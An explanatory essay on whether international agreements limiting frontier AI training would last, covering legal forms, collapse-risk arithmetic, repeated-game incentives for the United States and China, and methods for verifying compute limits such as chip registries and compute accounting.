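# The durability and political vulnerability of international AI agreements

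## What an AI agreement is and what it means for one to last

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between governments about the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. It can be anything from a sentence that two presidents endorse at a summit to a treaty with inspectors. Governments have made milder agreements since 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI and human rights, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Researchers outside government have drafted far more demanding agreements, under which states would cap or halt the training of the most powerful systems and let their rivals check that they had done so. No government has signed one of these,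 and it is an open question whether one would last long if signed.

These drafts are about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data. Training sets the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

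Drafters focus on compute because it is the easiest input to monitor. Weights can be stolen on a storage device and algorithms are only ideas, but frontier training needs thousands of AI chips, which come from a handful of factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies compute as among the most promising points for checking what developers do.

Two of the demanding drafts are detailed enough to test. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about losing control of AI. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at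 all cognitive tasks. The coalition would cap training compute, track chips and restrict research until the danger had passed, potentially for decades.

The other is "Plan A", from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China pause training and then resume it together. Each side can see the other's research, and both raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

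### Why governments would agree to limits

A government that worries about advanced AI could slow down its own developers. The serious risks include loss of control over the systems, their use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, upheaval in labour markets, and a rival's sudden military advantage. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

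But a government that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years until the next developer caught up. These figures are rough and will have changed since, but the underlying problem is the same. Each government fears both the technology and falling behind in it, and it can act on the first fear only if it has some answer to the second.

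*Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, describes Plan A's joint limit as essentially an arms control deal that lets the United States and China each take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners. China would have a further reason to sign because, as Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a country losing a race benefits from an enforced tie. Washington might refuse for the same reason. The newsletter writer Friedman's main complaint, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that two governments can share a danger and still find no division of the gains that both accept.

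Washington and Beijing also cannot take each other's word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was yet worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

### Legal forms and levels of ambition

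Agreements differ in how firmly they bind and in how much they demand, and these two things vary separately.

The loosest form of agreement is the political statement, which creates no legal duty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, this seemingly uncontroversial sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China was wary of American proposals on risk reduction. A memorandum of understanding is a written plan of cooperation, usually between ministries and usually without legal force. The United States and Britain signed one in April 2024 on developing tests for advanced AI models.

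An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president can conclude it without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The best-known example is the 1972 Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, which President Nixon concluded this way and Congress approved by ordinary joint resolution. A ratified treaty is the firmest kind of agreement. The Council of Europe's convention is a framework convention, a type of treaty in which states first accept general obligations and can fill in the details later through protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report the argument that this type lets states commit firmly where they already agree and loosely where the science or the politics is unsettled.

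The record of arms control gives only weak support for ranking these forms by how long the resulting agreements should last. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments that President Obama never submitted to the Senate for its consent as a treaty, and his successor abandoned it in 2018. The Senate did consent to New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

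The least ambitious form of agreement is dialogue. American and Chinese officials held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The next level is incident notification, in which governments promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States announced such a channel with China in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Shared testing goes further because it requires access to the models. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

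Limits on training are the most demanding level, and the MIRI draft is the fullest example. Its signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and smaller runs would need no permission. Some existing models exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to get below the agreed limits.

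### Four ways for an agreement to end

An agreement's durability is how long it constrains what its parties do, which can be much shorter than the time it stays formally in force.

An agreement collapses when it ends openly, because a party withdraws, suspends its obligations or declares that it will no longer comply. Expiry is a kind of collapse, since it also openly frees the parties, but it should be treated separately because they know the date from the beginning and can prepare for it or exploit it. New START, which went through both, entered into force in February 2011, was suspended by Russia in February 2023 and expired in February 2026. It lasted fifteen years if counted to its expiry, or twelve by the stricter count, which ends at Russia's suspension.

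Erosion is slower and harder to date. The parties still comply with the agreement, but it constrains them less over time. For AI the most likely cause is technical progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal training run could reach the capability that required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement was signed. That is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The MIRI draft therefore limits research as well as compute. It also allows the head of the coalition's technical body to tighten the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could let the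 cap erode by doing nothing.

In a covert violation, a party breaks the agreement while claiming to comply. According to an AI Futures Project estimate, quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a hidden project of about that size would need something over a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The agreement would appear to be working during that time, but it would last only until the project succeeded. If the other side finds the project before then, the agreement may well collapse.

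The two drafting groups disagree about which of these endings to fear most. Scher and colleagues want a halt long enough to solve the problem of aligning AI with human purposes, and they reason that leaders can always shorten a long halt later. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that even a well-implemented halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. Plan A would therefore use the time while the deal holds to scale up cautiously. The summary acknowledges that the choice depends on durability, and that someone who thinks the deal is stable and doubts that building stronger systems early would help with safety should prefer the halt.

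### The arithmetic of survival

A little arithmetic makes such disagreements easier to state. Let *h* be the annual collapse risk, the probability that an agreement in force at the start of a year collapses during that year. The probability of surviving one year is then 1 − *h*. To last *n* years, the agreement must survive each year in turn, so the probabilities multiply to give (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Annual collapse risk | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Even odds of survival until |
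|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 years |

Risks that sound tolerable for a single year add up quickly. The same formula can convert a risk over many years into an annual one. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 6.3%. That figure includes serious impairment, which may leave the agreement in force. A halt on MIRI's timescale would need a lower annual risk, no more than 2.3% for at least even odds of lasting thirty years.

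Holding *h* constant is a crude simplification. Risk presumably jumps when a new leader takes office or a war breaks out. It may fall as officials get used to inspections and companies adapt to the rules. It may also rise as the agreement ages, because chips and algorithms improve every year and make cheating cheaper, as Alexander argues about Plan A. If the risk varies from year to year, we multiply the separate yearly chances of survival instead of raising one number to a power. An expiry date has to be modeled separately, because the agreement is certain to end on that day unless the parties renew it.

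A less obvious difficulty is that nobody knows an agreement's annual risk, *h*. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be a solid one with a 2% annual risk or a shaky one with 18%. The average risk is 10%, which corresponds in the table to a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The correct figure is 48%, the average of 82% for the solid kind and 14% for the shaky kind. If the agreement does last ten years, the odds are about six to one that it was the solid kind. A long record of survival is thus some evidence of low future risk, even if nothing about the agreement has improved with time. An agreement in its first year has no such record, so the error in any single figure for *h* is largest when the designers need the figure.

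### Durability and value

An agreement that requires nobody to give anything up can last indefinitely. The statement on nuclear weapons may well outlive every ambitious AI treaty, since neither government has much reason to repudiate it, but its survival would be little evidence that it had made anyone safer. An agreement's durability matters only to the extent that the parties act differently while it holds.

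As a rough illustration, if a demanding agreement has a 20% risk of collapse each year and a modest one has a 5% risk, the demanding one will complete about 3.6 of its first ten years on average, and the modest one about 7.6. The demanding agreement is therefore the better choice if it does a little more than twice as much good in each year it lasts. It does not seem hard for a real limit on training to do that much more good than a hotline.

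Counting the years an agreement stays in force leaves out how dangerous the world is after it collapses. Under Plan A, the two countries keep building data centres while the rules restrict the research that would use them most dangerously. The researcher Tom Davidson has called this extra compute "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. The first year after a collapse might therefore be more dangerous than if the countries had never signed.

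## Testing whether each government gains by staying in

No court can compel the United States or China to keep an AI agreement. Each government will stay in only while it expects to do better by complying than by cheating or leaving. Game theorists usually study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. In any one period, a government can get one of four payoffs:

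- *T* if it cheats while the other side complies (the temptation)
- *R* if both comply
- *P* if both race
- *S* if it complies while the other side cheats

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If the two governments played it only once, both would race. But an agreement runs for years, and each government can respond to what the other did earlier.

### The condition for complying

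Suppose each government complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races permanently. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with the current one. At δ = 0.95, a payoff next period counts for 95% as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff in two periods counts for 0.95², or about 90%.

A government that always complies receives *R* in every period. With each payoff weighted by how far off it is, the total comes to *R*/(1 − δ). A government that cheats receives *T* for the *k* periods that the other side takes to find out, and *P* in every period after that. Its total is [*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Complying pays if the total for compliance is at least as large as the total for cheating, which simplifies to:

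δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The right-hand side is the cheater's extra gain in each period before discovery, divided by the drop in its payoff after discovery. The left-hand side is the weight the government puts today on what happens once the other side finds out.

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.95 and discovery takes four periods, the left-hand side is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. This is above the threshold, so a government does better by complying. Compliance is worth 60 in total and cheating about 35.

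### When a government expects the agreement to end

An agreement can also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a change of government. Let *q* be the probability of this in each period. A government receives next period's benefits only if the agreement survives until then, so δ(1 − *q*) replaces δ in the condition. If *q* is 0.15, the new weight is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81 per period. Over four periods it falls to 0.43, which is below the threshold of 0.5. A government then gains by cheating, even though the payoffs, the governments' patience and the speed of detection have not changed.

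A government that expects an agreement to end soon has more reason to cheat. Cheating trades the agreement's future benefits for a gain now, and if few of those benefits are left, the cheater has less to lose when the other side finds out. The political scientist James Fearon includes this effect in a widely used model of international agreements. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) counts elections, unstable governments and random domestic pressure to renege among the things that make leaders discount the future.

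The table keeps the same payoffs and patience and varies only the risk of political collapse.

| Risk of political collapse per period | Left-hand side when discovery takes 4 periods | Longest detection lag at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 13 periods |
| 5% | 0.66 | 6 periods |
| 10% | 0.53 | 4 periods |
| 15% | 0.43 | 3 periods |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2 periods |

With a detection lag of four periods, cheating becomes the better choice when *q* passes about 11.5%. Nobody could measure political risk precisely enough to tell 10% from 13%, yet a government should comply at 10% and cheat at 13%. If each government suspects that the other is making the same calculation, a rumour of collapse could cause one. At a 15% risk, detecting violations in three periods instead of four would be enough to make complying the better choice.

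The formula probably understates the temptation to cheat. It assumes that both governments get *P* after a political collapse, whatever they did before it. But a government with a secret project would enter the new race with a head start, so it might start cheating at a lower value of *q* than the table shows.

### Why a long future can delay the deal

Patience makes agreements easier to enforce, so scholars of cooperation long considered it helpful. Fearon derives essentially the same condition as above, but adds an earlier stage in which the two governments must choose between two possible deals. Each government prefers a different deal and can hold out in the hope that the other gives way.

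Leaders who care a lot about the future value the better deal more, because they expect to enjoy it for longer. They also lose less by waiting, because an agreement next year is almost as good to them as one today. Both sides therefore hold out longer. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year and the average delay is about a year. At a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives five years. These are averages for the least efficient outcome of his model, and governments may settle sooner if they can split the difference or if one compromise seems the natural choice.

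The terms the governments agree on also affect how well the agreement holds. Suppose they divide the benefits of compliance 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 3. The favoured government's threshold falls to 0.25 and the other's rises to 0.75. With a 5% risk of political collapse and a four-period lag, the disadvantaged government would cheat under the unequal deal but comply under the equal one. The problem Friedman raises about dividing the gains under Plan A therefore affects whether the agreement lasts, as well as whether governments sign it.

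Fearon also gives a reason to be careful with the historical record. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they think they could never enforce, so existing treaties come mostly from cases where enforcement looked manageable. Their good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence of how an agreement that is harder to enforce would fare, and a halt on frontier training may well be such an agreement.

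### A lead that might be decisive

The repeated game assumes that the injured side can always retaliate. That is reasonable for tariffs, but a government that cheated on an AI agreement might gain such a large lead that its rival could no longer retaliate. If the cheater could expect to receive *T* permanently, it would not comply, however patient it was.

The decision to comply then depends on the chance that the rival discovers the project before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose a cheater ends up with *P* if the rival does so and with *T* if it does not. Complying is worthwhile if that chance is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), the same ratio as before. With the payoffs above, this threshold is 50%.

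*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a version of this game to a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. That deterrent is weaker than it sounds, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The time available to discover a secret project shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips even though they have stopped improving their models. In Gan's example, their compute doubles every six months. A secret project by the follower would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability if it began on the first day of the pause, but 5.7 months if it began two years later. The governments then need more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of discovery, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement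 is worth to them. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring means the governments never have reason to begin, and halving it extends the agreement to 31.8 months, which is still shorter than the five years planned for Plan A's pause.

Countries that are more closely matched have even less time. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

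Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also treats any overtaking as decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Overtaking is therefore a disaster only if even a temporary lead is dangerous. The underlying mechanism still seems sound. Because of it, a fixed set of payoffs can be out of date within months, and a government that passes the test when it signs may fail it at the first review.

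### Shifting power

The growth of compute is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A country that is becoming stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to act while it still can. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) restates the standard result that a declining power will attack to forestall the shift in power unless war would be damaging enough to deter it.

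Retaliation does not solve this problem. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat can fail when current dealings change future bargaining power, because the injured side may be too weak to retaliate by the time it needs to. Patience can make the problem worse, because the more a government that is losing power cares about the future, the more it has to fear from being weak later.

An AI agreement could run into this even if neither country cheats. Suppose the equal deal above slowly becomes unequal because one country is better at turning permitted AI into economic and military strength, and uses that strength to demand better terms. The other country's *R* falls from 3 towards 2, and its threshold rises from 0.5 towards 0.75. That country may leave or cheat before the balance has shifted far.

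Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about the balance of power and each think it could win a war. They also report that Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear deterrent, and a country that can still threaten nuclear retaliation has less to fear from falling behind. But a government that wrongly feared for its deterrent could still be quick to strike in a crisis.

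A leading country could try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them. It concludes that this would be difficult if they were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. If they were unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, even partial assurances might keep them from becoming fearful enough to start a preventive war.

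Leaders and followers will probably want different assurances. A leader would prefer to promise only not to build weapons that threaten others, since it could then keep developing AI for everything else. A follower that accepted this might be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen weapon became possible, so it has reason to demand limits on the overall balance of power while it still has something to bargain with.

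### A danger that both sides share

The analysis so far assumes that a government that cheats has only its rival to fear. If advanced AI might escape human control, cheating also endangers the government that does it, so *T* is lower than it looks.

Suppose racing, whether by one country or both, carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. The expected value of *T* falls from 5 to 4 and that of *P* from 1 to 0.8, while *R* stays at 3. The threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.31. A government that expected a 15% risk of political collapse in each period would have cheated before, but now complies because 0.43 is above the new threshold. If the chance of catastrophe is above 40%, *T* is less than *R* and a government gains nothing by cheating on a partner who complies.

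The game is then a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to comply if the other does and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence already has this form. A government would then need to be only sufficiently confident, never certain, that the other side was complying, and imperfect verification could provide that confidence. The argument is convincing if leaders believe in the danger, but their beliefs matter more here than the actual risk. A president who puts the risk at 2% still faces something very close to a prisoner's dilemma.

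The two governments may also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear losing control enough, and both race if neither fears it much, especially when they are nearly level. In one of the cases in between, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and would rather be safe, but the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Only the leader would then gain by staying in an agreement to pause. Pausing is rational in a wider range of cases if winning brings less of an advantage, or if the states are unsure whether they could build superintelligence at all. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on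 superintelligence.

A very large shared danger can also undermine an agreement by making the threat to resume racing hard to believe. The threat deters cheating only if the injured government would carry it out, which requires *P* to be higher than *S*. When Gan assumes that an all-out race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, a leader that discovers a secret project would rather stay paused than join in, so the follower can cheat without fearing a response. After about six months of safety research, the race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 the time left to discover a secret project is too short, so the agreement works for only about four months.

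### The stability argument for hardware guarantees

In an earlier attempt to quantify these incentives, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement that relied on enforcement built into AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to other governments what the chip had computed, or could block forbidden computations.

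They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Staying in pays if

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. The agreement is then stable if cheating first gives less than a 74% chance of winning, and they think fast verification could keep the chance well below that. But the limit depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to bring it back up to 75%.

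If *d* is high enough, a government would not gain by cheating even if it were certain to win. Setting *p* to 1 in the inequality shows that this happens when *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*W*. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality. If winning is worth four times as much as the agreement, their threshold is a 25% risk, but the correct threshold is 75%.

Their model values both defeat by a human rival and a catastrophe at 0, although they acknowledge that a government would probably prefer defeat. Valuing defeat at 0.3 makes cheating slightly more attractive and lowers the limit in their main example from 74% to 68%.

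Aarne and Petrie consider a serious objection to verification-only agreements, the simpler of the two kinds the chips could support. In these agreements, the chips prove what each government is doing but do not stop it from breaking the rules. Both sides would therefore hold large amounts of unrestricted compute, the "dry tinder" that Davidson described in Plan A. If a short burst of forbidden training could produce a decisive advantage, each side would have a strong reason to go first. Chips that enforced the rules would seem safer, because no government could suddenly abandon those rules.

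Aarne and Petrie reply that the freedom to break the rules quickly also protects the other side. A government that sees its rival cheat can lift its own limits immediately, so the cheater gains little from going first and its chance of winning stays close to 50%. If the chips enforced the rules, a government that had secretly learned to disable the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. Under a verification-only agreement, cheating would succeed only if the cheater won within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. They add that the more dangerous a breakdown would be, the more reason both sides have to avoid it.

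The reply is persuasive about cheating on monitored chips. It is weaker for a hidden data centre, which might run for months before anyone found it. It also does not cover an agreement that collapses for unrelated political reasons. Fear of what comes next may stop a government from cheating, but it will not prevent a collapse brought on by an election, and unrestricted compute will be available after a collapse whatever the cause.

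### Whether a government that expects to win should sign

All of this assumes that both governments prefer mutual compliance to racing each other, but a government that expects to win may prefer the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each of two players gets 2 per round if both cut corners on safety and 1 if both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and an agreement has nothing to enforce because both players already have the outcome they prefer. A risk of disaster that builds up over the race changes the game. Always playing safe is worth 59 in total and always cutting corners is worth 68 before accounting for that risk, so mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the risk exceeds about 13%.

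The case for racing has a similar structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace it to four assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Some advocates of racing add that safety research needs more capable systems to study. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, a country that is ahead would give up its victory by signing an agreement.

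Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. Speed makes loss of control and preventive war more likely, and the winner would suffer from both. They also doubt that building AGI first would bring complete domination. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they think this certainty is misplaced, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

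The two sides disagree mostly about the numbers in Aarne and Petrie's inequality. Their main values make winning worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. With these values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, compared with 1 from the agreement. It should refuse to sign, unless it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17% or the follower offers concessions that make the agreement worth 8% more. If the leader thinks winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, though, the risk would have to be above 58% for it to sign, and few governments are likely to believe the risk is that high.

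An agreement is therefore harder to reach or keep when the lead is small, because near-equals have little time to catch each other cheating, and when it is large, because the leading country has little reason to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to this gap. A seven-month lead may be workable for an agreement, but only if the US government does not expect the lead to grow.

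American officials have faced this choice before. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against early arms control because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He wrote that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms. In his reading, the American government knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States.

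## Detecting violations

The 1972 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, such as silos, because each side could count them in satellite photographs. Compliance with an AI agreement is harder to check. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

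Besides reducing the gains from cheating, verification reassures governments that would comply if others did, and it gives leaders evidence to show sceptics at home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that lobbyists in Washington appear to have blocked a push for AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. A president could answer that argument with inspection reports from Chinese data centres, but not with Beijing's word alone.

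### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues break the task into four checks. To check the computing that a government declares, inspectors must confirm that each model and its outputs came from the work reported, and that the model has the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test. To check for undeclared computing, they must account for all the chip time in known data centres, and rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

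A competent cheater will cheat wherever the checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from declared data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheater will build a hidden one and face a 20% chance of being caught. The real chance may be even lower, because a cheater could also commit small violations in several places, each too minor to notice.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four checks on its own once fully developed. One layer uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one tapping the data that passes between chips and the other measuring physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

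The six layers are meant to detect large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Enforcing the MIRI draft would require detecting smaller ones. Two thousand H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. A project could therefore break the limit while staying too small for the six layers to catch reliably.

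### Finding the chips

Most of these checks are easier if inspectors know where the chips are. According to the United Nations brief on verification, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but that a cheater could spread a training run over many smaller sites.

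The simplest system needs no new technology. Each government declares its data centres and the chips in them, and a registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors visit and count a random sample. Cameras and guards make sure nobody moves chips between visits. New chips enter the registry at the factory, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up such a registry in less than a year.

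Tracking existing AI chips is the hard part, since there are millions of them and no known central record. It helps that a few large American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions that some developers mainly rent their computing power, so a list of owners does not show who is training what.

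Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places around the world, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. If the answer arrives within a millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. However, anyone who extracts the chip's private key, a secret number that proves its identity, can make another machine answer in its place.

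H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to make up a large share of the world's stock. It might be quicker to fit existing chips with the kind of tamper-resistant processor that Aarne and Petrie studied. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and about a year to produce and install.

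### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found the chips, they can audit them through what researchers call compute accounting:

1. The operator declares every job that its chips ran.
2. Inspectors pick some of the jobs at random and re-run them on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
3. Sensors give a separate estimate of how much computing the site did in total.
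4. Inspectors subtract the declared jobs from the total and ask whether the remainder could hold a forbidden training run.

Random sampling works well against large violations. If inspectors re-run one job in 1,000, a cheater who falsifies 100 jobs has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

Total computation is harder to estimate. A 5% error in the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over three months, which is sixteen times the limit in the MIRI draft. Lower limits require more accurate sensors.

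Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But each government would have to trust that the supplier had not left a back door, and it might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Network taps, or power meters and similar sensors, could go onto existing chips. The strongest taps need redesigned hardware around the chips, and the sensor method probably needs a separate trusted cluster for re-running jobs. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all of these technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

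A cruder method is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange large updates, whereas answering a user requires sending only a little text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside. If a group could send only 10 megabytes per second, sending one update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. The operator would not have to show anyone its code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. The limit would probably become less effective as developers learn to train with smaller, less frequent updates.

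### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. The United Nations brief suggests protecting employees who attest to whether their employer's claims are true. Inspectors could also question staff and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without the other government's permission, but they may struggle to convince third countries with evidence from secret sources.

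Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three layers are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 staff then has a 92% chance of being reported within the year, and one with 50 staff has a 22% chance. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and these layers will become less effective.

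The table lists the time estimates for the main methods. The hardware estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), and the estimate for Plan A's monitoring system comes from Astral Codex Ten.

| Method | Time until use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Less than 1 year | Does not show what chips compute |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Little preparation | Depends on the loyalty of insiders |
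| Plan A's monitoring of data centres | 1–2 years | Much of the system does not exist yet |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 2–3 years | Possible back doors |
| Secure location checks in new chips | At least 2 years, then over a year to spread | Theft of the chip's key |

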